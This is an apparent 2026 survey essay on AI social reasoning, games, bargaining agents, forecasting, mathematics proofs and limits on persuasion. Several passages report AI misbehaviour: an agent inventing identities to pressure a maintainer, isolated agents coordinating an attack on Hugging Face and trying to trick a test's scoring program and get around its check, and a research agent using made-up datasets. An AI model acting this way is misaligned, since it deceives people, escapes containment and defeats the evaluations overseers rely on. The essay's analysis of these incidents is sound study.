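Written stories make understanding people easier because the writer has already picked out details that matter. One of the stories by Street and colleagues mentions a raised eyebrow, which in life someone would have to notice and recognize as important. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) describes a test that restores some of this difficulty. One player knows where a treasure is, and the other has to work it out from the first player's movements and facial expressions, with a chance to ask a question only every third round. Text-only tests are fairer to a chatbot that will only ever exchange text, but even that chatbot has to work out which of a user's remarks are important.

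The human comparison groups are also narrow. Strachan and colleagues recruited native English speakers, and Street and colleagues recruited native English speakers in Britain. What counts as a faux pas or a hint differs between cultures, so a model could match these participants and still misread people elsewhere. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes field-experiment predictions that were about 78% accurate overall but less accurate for studies in non-Western settings. A system sold worldwide may therefore understand some users much better than others.

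### The level of each ability

On the four-level scale (median person, median professional, best human, beyond any human), present systems stand at different levels for different parts of social reasoning:

| Ability | Level the tests support | Comparison still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking beliefs in written stories | At least the median person | Stories hard enough to separate good readers from the best |
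| Inferring intentions and emotions from text | Above the median person | Therapists, negotiators and others who do this for a living |
| Predicting the average result of an experiment | Median professional, probably higher | The best human forecasters against the newest models |
| Predicting one particular person | None established | A friend or relative of that person |
| Using all this in live conversation | None established | People playing the same games and holding the same conversations |

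The first rating could be too low, because people already get nearly everything right on simple false-belief stories. A system far better than any human would score the same as an ordinary adult. The rating for predicting experiments is the best supported, because researchers compared GPT-4 with experts on a task close to the experts' own work, and newer models forecast better than early ones.

The last rating may be consistent with AI's win over expert persuaders in live conversation. The number of factual claims accounted for most of the differences between persuaders in that contest, and a system can produce facts without understanding the person who reads them. Present systems may therefore be winning arguments with little insight into the individual listener. If so, a system that gained this insight would extend the lead AI already has.

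## Testing strategy, bargaining and deception

A system that understood each listener would still have to decide how to use that knowledge, and the listener might change course in response. Researchers test this strategic reasoning with three kinds of task. Closed games such as chess and poker have fixed rules and a clear winner. In bargaining, two sides look for a deal that both prefer to no deal, and they may propose almost anything. Open-ended plans, such as winning an election or taking over a market, have no list of legal moves and often involve opponents the planner has never heard of. Computers have beaten the best people at some closed games for decades, so another such victory is weak evidence of skill at bargaining or open-ended planning.

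### Pluribus and Cicero

Pluribus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. It practised against copies of itself, becoming more likely to choose the actions that would have won more. This gave it a rough strategy for the whole game, which it refined during each hand by searching a few moves ahead. The search assumed that each opponent could switch among several ways of playing, such as folding more often or raising more often, and looked for play that would hold up against all of them. Over 10,000 hands, Pluribus won about five big blinds per 100 hands. (The big blind is a compulsory bet that players use as a unit of measurement.) That is strong evidence of superhuman poker, but Pluribus could only play poker and never had to talk to anyone.

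Cicero, which Meta built in 2022, played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, make promises that nobody can enforce, and then reveal their moves at the same time. Cicero predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation so far, and chose its own moves in response. A language model then wrote messages to fit this plan. In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than once. But it didn't face a field of champions, so the result doesn't show that it was better than the best human.

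### General models in closed games

Today's commercial models were not built for any particular game. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had the leading models of February 2026 play one another at chess, two-player poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden identities. The best chess players were Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Some weaker models proposed so many illegal moves that they needed more than five extra attempts per game. Most of the illegal moves came after the opening, which the models had probably memorised.

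The models ranked differently in poker. GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 15.2, apparently because it was too cautious. It folded 44% of the time when its opponent opened with a raise. GPT-5 mini lost 94.9, more than the maximum of 75 that a player would lose by folding every hand.

GPT-5.2's win rate was about nine times that of Pluribus, but Pluribus played against professionals, while no people took part in GPT-5.2's matches. A win rate measures the gap between opponents, so we can't tell from these matches how GPT-5.2 would do against a good human player.

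Perfect play is a standard that doesn't depend on the other contestants. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) had a computer invent new two-player card games, some with auctions or secret simultaneous moves, so that models could not have memorised them. For 27 of the games, they calculated an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. On average, nobody can beat a player who follows the equilibrium if both sides take turns in each seat.

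Five leading models broke even against equilibrium play, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a chip per deal, and no human could have expected to do better against that opponent. The three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra ranked first in the tournament, but its lead was too small to be sure it was the strongest model. It made a move as good as any available in 99.1% of its decisions.

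But a player who breaks even against a perfect opponent can still be beaten by others. Someone who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random, but loses to anyone who notices the habit. The strongest models also tended to give the same answer every time. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that in the solved games, an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal by exploiting this. The hardest games were too large to solve, so the researchers could only compare models with one another in those games.

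Models did less well at working out how a particular opponent played. When researchers gave GPT-5.4 the exact strategy of the computer program it was playing, it scored about 1 on a scale from 0 (the worst response) to 1 (the best). When they hid the strategy, its score fell to 0.81, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from about 1 to 0.71. Models also gained nothing measurable from reasoning more about their opponents in the games where the opponent mattered most, although planning ahead helped in games that rewarded it. Each match lasted only one deal, which left little time to learn an opponent's habits.

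The two studies seem to conflict on whether strategic skill is general. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that models ranked differently in different games. In the card-game study, however, the ranking of ten models closely matched their ranking across six new games, including a market and a negotiation (a correlation of 0.95). That study included much weaker models, which makes a consistent ranking easier to find, and all of its games came from the same software. Some general strategic skill probably separates strong models from weak ones, but it doesn't predict which of two strong models will be better at poker.

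On the four-level scale, specialised programs are beyond any human at chess, Go and poker. In small card games, the best general models do as well as anyone could against a perfect opponent. Their level in larger games is less certain, because these studies did not compare them with people.

### Agents that bargain for people

Suppose a seller would accept $40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $70. Any price in between leaves both better off, and bargaining decides how they divide the $30 difference. The side with the better negotiator should get more of it.

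In December 2025, for *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had Claude interview 69 employees about which belongings they wanted to sell and what they wanted to buy, then negotiate for them without checking back. Anthropic ran four versions of the market. Employees later exchanged the goods from only one, in which the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two versions, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

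For the same item, Opus on average got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Together, the average differences suggest that an item would sell for about $5.13 more when Opus sold to Haiku than when Haiku sold to Opus, which is a quarter of the average price. Someone who bought and sold the average number of items would lose about $14 by having Haiku instead of Opus. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

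The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. They rated their deals about as fair as the others did (4.06 compared with 4.05, where 4 is neutral). At the end, participants ranked their results from all four markets without knowing which model had represented them in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results Opus got and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be chance. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest ability to tell the difference. But if people can't spot a gap when they see the results side by side, they are unlikely to spot it in ordinary life, where they would see only one result. Such gaps could therefore add to inequality without prompting complaints.

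Telling agents to bargain aggressively didn't help much either. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set. Buyers who did so didn't pay less.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied larger sums by simulating sales of electronics, vehicles and property. They used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong negotiator and three older or smaller models as weak ones. Both sides knew the list price, and the seller also knew the wholesale cost.

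| Weaker agent | Average price between two strong agents | Weaker agent buys | Weaker agent sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | About $20, across all deals | Pays $2.45 more | Gets $2.68 less |
| Qwen 14B (Zhu and colleagues) | $1,423,090 | Pays $15,744 more | Gets $97,520 less |
| Qwen 7B (same study) | $1,423,090 | Pays $31,543 more | Gets $108,294 less |
| GPT-3.5 (same study) | $1,423,090 | Pays $29,609 more | Gets $201,110 less |

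The weak buyers in the simulation paid 1–2% more, while the weak sellers got 7–14% less. The design probably explains much of this difference. When both agents were strong, the buyer got only 6% off the list price, so a buyer that got no discount would have paid just 6.5% more. A seller's price could fall much further, to the wholesale cost or below.

The weakest seller's price was 14% lower, which the paper describes as earning 14% less, but its profit would fall by much more. If an item costs the seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a 14% lower price cuts the profit from $20 to $6. The weaker models also made plain mistakes. Qwen 7B exceeded its user's spending limit in 11.8% of cases, and some buyers revealed their budget and then accepted a price above the list price. No people were relying on these agents, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have noticed.

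Even capable models seem to lack some basic bargaining skills. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this early and accurately but did not reliably get better deals. They gave the other side what it valued without consistently asking for something valuable in return, and the opening offers largely determined the outcome. Similarly, in the theory-of-mind tests, a model could identify what a character knew and then fail to use that information.

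In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models also conceded more when their position was strong and less when it was weak. A strong position, such as having another good offer, should let a buyer concede less. More capable models may make fewer of these mistakes. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared how models and perfectly rational bargainers would negotiate simulated supply contracts. The rational bargainers would reach any worthwhile deal within two rounds. More capable models secured more value and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off.

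Opening offers sway people too, so being swayed by them does not alone put the models below human negotiators. Leading models can complete ordinary small sales that people consider fair. That puts them at roughly the level of the median person, and these results don't support a higher rating. To test whether the newest models negotiate at a professional level, researchers would have to set them against experienced negotiators with real money at stake.

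### Misleading others for advantage

A negotiator can also gain by lying, but false statements are not always strategic. In Project Deal, a Claude agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog apologised for a slow reply, saying it had been busy moving house. This was false but gained it nothing, and Anthropic suspects the model was imitating a person chatting online. Evidence of strategic deception has to show that the system had reason to know the truth and stood to gain if someone else believed the falsehood.

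Werewolf meets both conditions. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who agree on a victim each night. By day, everyone debates and votes on whom to expel. The werewolves know each other's roles and win by convincing the other players that they are innocent. One villager, the seer, can learn another player's role each night but has to convince the others that the information is true.

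In about 31,000 games between models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did best overall, with positive results both as werewolves and as villagers. GPT-5 mini did badly in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly as the seer, perhaps because it could not share what it knew without looking suspicious. At least at the top and bottom of the ranking, models that were good at deceiving others were also good at finding deceivers. A better model might therefore help protect people from manipulation as well as manipulate them, but we can't tell from the game which effect would be larger when the target is a person.

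Werewolf also measures ability more than inclination, because the rules require some players to lie. The same is true of the quiz and conspiracy experiments, in which models misled people effectively when researchers told them to. It is more worrying when an agent deceives someone without being told to, as one did when it invented several identities to pressure a software maintainer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has proposed that investigators of such incidents establish, among other things, whether the agent took active steps to deceive people, whether several copies colluded, and whether particular training had reinforced the behaviour. Single incidents show that this kind of deception happens, but to estimate how often, we would also need to know how many times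 agents could have deceived someone and did not.

### Forecasting contests

An open-ended plan depends on predictions about the world. Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting contests, launched a new benchmark in February 2026. Its best human forecasters were still ahead of AI at the time, but Metaculus projected that AI could overtake them by the middle of 2027.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In one question, entrants had to predict whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

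The win did not necessarily mean that Metaculus's projection had come true early, because the cup was not a controlled contest between AI and Metaculus's chosen professionals. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), published in Telling the Future and written by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. The human participants shared a prize of only $5,000, which gave the best forecasters little financial reason to spend weeks on it. Better evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which found in July that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, on a regularly updated set of questions.

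Much of AI's strength in forecasting seems to come from how much research it can do. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results published in Amharic. Companies also combine models from different developers and have them debate the answer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* argues that hard-to-explain human judgment matters less than its author once thought, because people often rely on it when they don't have time for a proper analysis.

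Betting profits are less convincing evidence. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Someone who bet everything on a coin toss each time would need about 16 wins in a row to match this, a chance of roughly one in 65,000. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that millions of Americans use such markets. With that many people betting, a few could make gains this large by luck. The developer may well have been skilled, but we heard about him because he won.

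A planner also needs conditional forecasts, such as whether a rival will cut its prices if we cut ours, which these contests rarely test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such questions in a test about a year earlier. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought it was still behind the best superforecasters on them. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner, who needs to know what the price cut itself would cause. Shops that cut their prices may lose customers afterwards because they cut them only when business was already bad.

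### Why real plans are hard to score

Researchers can measure skill at poker because each pair of models can play 20,000 hands. Important decisions in life are much rarer. If a strategist makes the right choice 60% of the time, and a coin toss would be right 50% of the time, researchers would need about 200 independent decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten major decisions a year, collecting them would take 20 years.

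Forecasting companies avoid waiting for feedback by testing systems on past events. They give a system only the information available on some past date, see what it predicts, then wipe its memory and try again with different instructions. This works because the forecast would not have changed what happened. The method can't test a plan that would have changed events, because historical records can't show, for example, how a rival would have responded to a price cut that nobody made.

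Hidden information makes it hard to judge a plan even after it has been carried out. In the poker matches, the models saw each other's cards after every hand, but a negotiator rarely learns the lowest price the other side would have taken. A client may therefore be satisfied with a poor deal, as the Project Deal participants were.

The rules can also change in ways that reward different skills. In one common version of Werewolf, the seer can announce their role at once and rely on the doctor, another villager, for protection every night. When Gemini 3 Pro played every role under these rules, the villagers won 73% of the games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues then made four rule changes, including a ban on protecting the same player twice in a row, and the villagers' win rate fell to 57%. In business or politics, opponents and lawmakers can change the rules while a plan is under way.

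A small business gives quicker feedback than an election, but testing a system by having it run one is still slow and hard to repeat. In 2025, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month and lost money, partly because it sold some goods below cost. That model is now old, and one month in one shop would be weak evidence even about a new model.

### Many copies working together

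A system that plans no better than a person could still have an advantage if thousands of copies worked on the same plan. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate during a security test found a way to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and that about 700 joined a single attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

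The agents divided the work much as a large organisation would. One agent handed out hundreds of tasks, about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of them to others. The agents developed shared commands such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" to avoid interfering with one another. Some acted as recruiters, persuading others to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the group useful information. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

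But the agents did not achieve their overall goal of finding a general way to trick the test's scoring program during the period METR studied. They sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict. Within hours, they had found answers that would probably have earned them a pass, but they believed the program would also check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to get around this check, which METR understands OpenAI had not included. Adding more copies may not correct such a mistake, because copies of the same model are likely to misread the same evidence in the same way.

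METR could not determine how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them, even with about 1,300 detailed records of their actions. The incident is therefore good evidence that large numbers of agents can organise themselves quickly, but weak evidence that they can carry out a good strategy.

The level that AI systems have reached in open-ended planning depends on the part of the task. The best specialised systems probably match the best human forecasters on questions resolved within a few months, but are probably still below that level at predicting the effects of an action. The evidence does not establish any level for choosing a plan and carrying it out against people who can respond, and a few impressive successes would not establish one without a count of the failures.

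## Judging how far superintelligence could go beyond present systems

Present AI systems argue better than experts in a typed conversation but bargain only about as well as an ordinary person. In mathematics, they have solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. How good a superintelligence could become at dealing with people depends partly on whether the methods behind those results work outside mathematics. It also depends on how much better anyone could get at predicting and influencing people.

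### Mathematics in 2026

The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When it launched the set in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). However, a high score on a test with known answers can't show that a system is better than the people who wrote the test.

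Open problems are a stricter test because nobody knows the answers. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be the same distance apart. *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (Shein, 2026) reports that, according to the company, outside mathematicians reviewed the result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later presented solutions to ten more open problems. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each but did not disclose how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

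On 6 October, OpenAI published a much larger release, with 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, which gave some idea of how often its unreleased model failed. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group answers one problem, the model made publishable progress on about 9% of the problems.

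Some of that progress may not hold up. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's statement that about half of the results were released without full verification. The 372 groups are therefore claimed results, and nobody knows yet how many are correct.

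Much of the confidence in the most famous results comes from Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows, after someone has rewritten the proof as code. A person still has to confirm that the code proves the right statement. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a Lean proof that the equations for fluid flow can break down, which would settle a question about 90 years old. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result massive but "not without controversy". A Cambridge team later found that the Lean code does not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Anders Hansen, who led the team, still thinks the code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

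On 10 November, five outside physicists whom OpenAI had asked to check its work were satisfied that it had proved half of a famous problem about Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces. They confirmed that the Lean code, about a million lines long, addressed the right question, but said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

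The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November is in a similar position. He chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, including some he does not yet fully understand. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that James Maynard of Oxford said he was 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct, but that nobody outside the team had confirmed that the code correctly states the hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, however, reports that specialists have certified the proof.

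Even if several of these claims fail, the rest would put AI beyond any human at proving some clearly stated conjectures. The lead may come from the amount of skilled work a model can do rather than from deeper insight. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. A company can run far more than ten copies of a model. But Witten expects the other half of the problem to take much longer because it has no such earlier work to build on.

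### Research without an answer key

Scientists also have to decide what evidence would settle a question and notice when an approach has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could do this. They gave it the central question of each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had each paper's authors grade its answer. The agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments.

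The agent did all the engineering without help, but its papers scored only 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. It had proposed much the same directions as the researchers, then ruled them out using small datasets, some of which it had made up. In both runs it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent. It sent its drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. They raised many of the problems the researchers later found, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats.

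Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the answers, and they had already answered the same questions their own way. Ordinary peer review is inconsistent too. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a rerun would reject about half of the accepted ones. But these two papers were not close to acceptance, and a repeat of one test with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. So in mid-2026, leading models were well below good professional researchers at open-ended AI research, even though at about the same time they were solving problems that mathematicians could not. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

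### Why checkable answers speed up training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes the model more likely to use approaches that scored well. When the task is to write a proof or a computer program, software can score the attempt quickly and almost without error. The model can make millions of attempts, and a flawed one wastes only computing power.

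Scoring persuasion takes a person's time, and each score is noisy. If changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers need about 9,800 conversations with each of two approaches to have an 80% chance of detecting that one is a single percentage point better. That comparison would take about as many conversations as the whole contest with expert persuaders. It would also measure only the immediate effect, since measuring lasting effects takes months.

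Political strategy is harder still to score, because the result comes after a long series of decisions. Barak and Edelman point out in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that if each step might lead to a dead end, the chance of getting a useful signal shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If the risk of a dead end is 5% at each step, 36% of attempts survive 20 steps and only 0.6% survive 100. Nobody can rerun an election to try a different decision, the way a chess program can return to an earlier position and try a different move. People also disagree about whether a policy worked, so a developer would have to choose whose judgment to use as the reward.

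Developers can partly avoid this by training a second model to stand in for people. The reward model that made Llama more persuasive did this with some success. But a stand-in can be wrong about people, and a system trained against it for long enough may learn to exploit its mistakes.

### Whether the gains carry over to people

Tadepalli treats persuasion as a rare chance to check this, because we can compare persuasion tests with elections, while most tasks without clear answers are hard to evaluate at all. AI does very well in the tests but has little visible effect on elections, so he concludes that we should also doubt that progress on checkable tasks will extend to fuzzy ones such as AI research. But low reply rates alone would keep the effect on elections small. A better test is whether models have become better at understanding and persuading people as they have become better at mathematics.

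There is some evidence that general training carries over to persuasion. The AI persuaders that beat the experts were ordinary commercial models following instructions, so they already had most of the skill they needed. But they seem to have won largely by producing relevant facts quickly, and developers already train models to do something much closer to that than to reading a stranger's mood.

Models have improved more slowly at predicting how people will behave. In Vivalt's forecasts of experiments, the part of the error that a better forecaster could have avoided fell by roughly two-fifths from GPT-5.1 to Astra. The rise from 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath looks much larger, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because a test score can jump when a model becomes just good enough to solve many similar problems.

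Gains from training on checkable tasks therefore seem to carry over to social tasks that depend on the same skills, such as recalling facts and following a long argument. There is little evidence that this training gives a system the skills it could learn only from people's reactions. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could collect those reactions, so this limit may be temporary. But some limits would remain even for a system with unlimited data and intelligence.

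### How far anyone can persuade a rational listener

One such limit comes from economics. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs the investigation, but he must report the result honestly, and the judge knows the design.

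With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because 30% is below 50%. With a perfect investigation, she convicts exactly the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can do better with a deliberately imperfect one. It always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and it also points to guilt for three-sevenths of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, this gives:

| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
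|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants (30) | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent defendants (70) | 30 | 40 |
| Judge's belief in guilt | 30 out of 60, or 50% | 0 out of 40, or 0% |
| Verdict | Convict | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 people, though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She is not making a mistake, because each of the 60 is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and the model assumes that she convicts when the two are equally likely.

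No investigation could lead the judge to convict more than 60% of defendants. If she is rational, her beliefs, averaged over all possible results, must equal the 30% she started with, because the results only divide the same 30 guilty people into groups. Here, she puts the chance of guilt at 50% in 60% of cases and at zero in the other 40%, which averages to 30%. If she convicts a share *q* of defendants, her belief must be at least 50% in those cases and can't be below zero in the others, so the average is at least *q* × 0.5. As the average is 0.3, *q* can't exceed 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%.

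More generally, a persuader's highest possible success rate is the listener's starting belief divided by the belief they need before they act, as long as this is less than one. A judge who needs to be 90% sure would convict at most 33% of the time. A gatekeeper who thinks there is a 1% chance that releasing an AI is right, and who needs to be 90% sure, would release it at most about 1% of the time. The persuader's intelligence isn't part of the formula, so a superintelligence could design a better investigation than a human prosecutor would, but it could not exceed the 60%.

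The limit holds only across all cases taken together. When the defendant is guilty, the judge's belief in guilt always rises from 30% to 50%, so a persuader with the facts on its side can move every listener. Robertson shows that the prosecutor still gains even when the judge hates convicting innocent people far more than she values a just verdict, provided he doesn't underestimate how strongly she feels. In other situations, a persuader gains nothing. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* describes a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work harder on a policy. When both start with the same beliefs, no policy experiment will raise the effort the politician can expect.

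### How real listeners differ from the judge

People often fail to account for how a persuader selected the evidence. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a test flags every guilty person and 10% of innocent ones. One positive result should raise a judge's belief that a defendant is guilty from 30% to 81%. But if the prosecutor secretly repeats the test until it flags the defendant, every defendant gets a positive result, and the correct belief is still 30%. A judge who doesn't suspect this believes each defendant is 81% likely to be guilty and convicts all 100.

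Something similar seems to have happened in the conspiracy experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues. Participants' beliefs moved substantially in whichever direction the AI argued. Rational listeners who knew that the researchers had picked the AI's side regardless of the truth would not have shifted their beliefs in either direction on average. The participants may have assumed that the AI was arguing for what the evidence showed.

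Other human weaknesses break the limit. People can count the same argument as new evidence each time they hear it. They get tired and stop checking. They overlook possibilities until someone mentions them, and a belief they have never formed can't be part of an average. A commenter on *Bayesian persuasion*, an online post that applies the model to persuasive AI, doubts that anyone could list every possible state of the world for most real decisions.

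In the model, the prosecutor also can't change what the judge wants or stands to gain. A companion chatbot isn't limited in this way, because someone who can't bear to disappoint it may do what it asks without believing anything new.

The limit is therefore a good guide to what honest persuasion could achieve with careful listeners, but a poor guide to manipulation. It also suggests that people can defend themselves by learning how a system selects its evidence. This brings them closer to the judge in the model, so greater intelligence would help the system less against them.

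### Chaos and the limits of prediction

Some things are unpredictable however clever the forecaster is. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially until they determine the outcome. Heninger (2023) uses pinball as an example. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown about 240 million times, so an error the size of an atom has become as large as the disk. Better measurements help little, because making them a million times more precise adds fewer than nine bounces to the forecast.

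Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that parts of the human brain may be chaotic. If so, even a superintelligence could not always predict how someone would respond to a remark, which would make precise, long-term control of that person harder. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to a common story in which a superintelligence simulates someone's brain, tries thousands of arguments on the simulation, and uses the one that works. Where the brain is chaotic, the simulation would stop matching the person within about a second. The best available predictions of people may then be rules of thumb like those we already use.

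But many useful predictions about people don't require a copy of anyone's brain. We may know that a friend will refuse a third drink without knowing exactly what she will be thinking in a minute. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that if chaos ruled out effective planning, it would rule out human planning too. We can't use chaos theory to answer the main question, which is how much predictable structure people have yet to discover.

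A planner can also avoid the chaotic parts of a problem or keep correcting for them. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* expects a capable system to choose plans that do not depend on unpredictable events. According to a reply to *You can’t predict a game of pinball*, the better someone can control an outcome, the less they need a long-range forecast. Rapid vibration, for example, can hold a chaotic double pendulum upright.

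Conversation allows the same kind of correction. A persuader can read each reply before choosing what to say next, so it rarely needs to predict more than a sentence or two ahead. Chaos is therefore a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could start a revolution with one well-chosen remark, but a weak reason to doubt that an assistant could persuade someone by talking to them every day and adjusting to their replies.

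### Barak and Edelman on long-term strategy

In their 2022 essay, Barak and Edelman argue that extra intelligence helps less as plans get longer. A sophisticated weather model predicts tomorrow's weather far better than a simple one does, but is hardly better at predicting a month ahead. They expect the same of companies and countries, where results depend on many people who are hard to predict. If they are right, an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

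They also argue that a superintelligent strategist would face people with powerful AI tools of their own for tasks such as engineering, forecasting and security, so its advantage would be much smaller than in the usual comparison with people working alone. People could judge each tool's work on its merits, without having to trust it with a ten-year plan.

Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, heads of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. They argue that if intelligence were the key to long-term leadership, the company heads and politicians should have scored highest.

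The scores can't support much of this. People do not become mayors by being the best available strategists, and AI Impacts notes that the pattern would also appear if leaders needed another quality, such as charisma, that doesn't always come with high intelligence. Among the company heads, those running the largest companies had the highest scores. The data also come entirely from humans, so we can infer little from them about a system far outside the human range.

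The general argument is stronger than the evidence from Sweden. Progress since 2022 fits the argument fairly well, because AI has improved most at producing proofs, which people or software can check once they are finished. AI Impacts agrees that the gap in strategy may be smaller than people expect, but doubts that it would be close to zero, since humans are also bad at many predictable things. A strategist that avoided ordinary mistakes, such as ignoring bad news or holding on to a failed plan, could outperform most organisations without predicting anything chaotic.

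### What evolution may already have optimised

People who could win allies and talk others into helping them probably had more surviving children, and so did people who were hard to fool. Evolution has therefore had a long time to improve both persuasion and resistance to it, but there was little selection for skill at algebraic geometry. For this reason, a commenter on the online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* guesses that superhuman mathematics will arrive long before superhuman persuasion. Altman, by contrast, predicted that superhuman persuasion would come early.

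The events of 2026 give some support to both views. AI passed expert debaters at typed argument, but its lead in mathematics is more impressive. However, it beat the debaters by more than they beat random laypeople, which should not have happened if evolution had brought humans close to the limit of persuasion.

Evolution did not prepare us for the conditions of the contest, in which people read 37 factual claims from a stranger in a quarter of an hour. Our ancestors argued face to face, with people they would meet again, about things they had often seen for themselves. The evolutionary argument is more plausible for settings closer to theirs, such as judging someone's sincerity in person, but nobody has tested AI against experts there. Evolved resistance may also help explain why people ignore messages from strangers and why the effect of a conversation mostly disappears within months.

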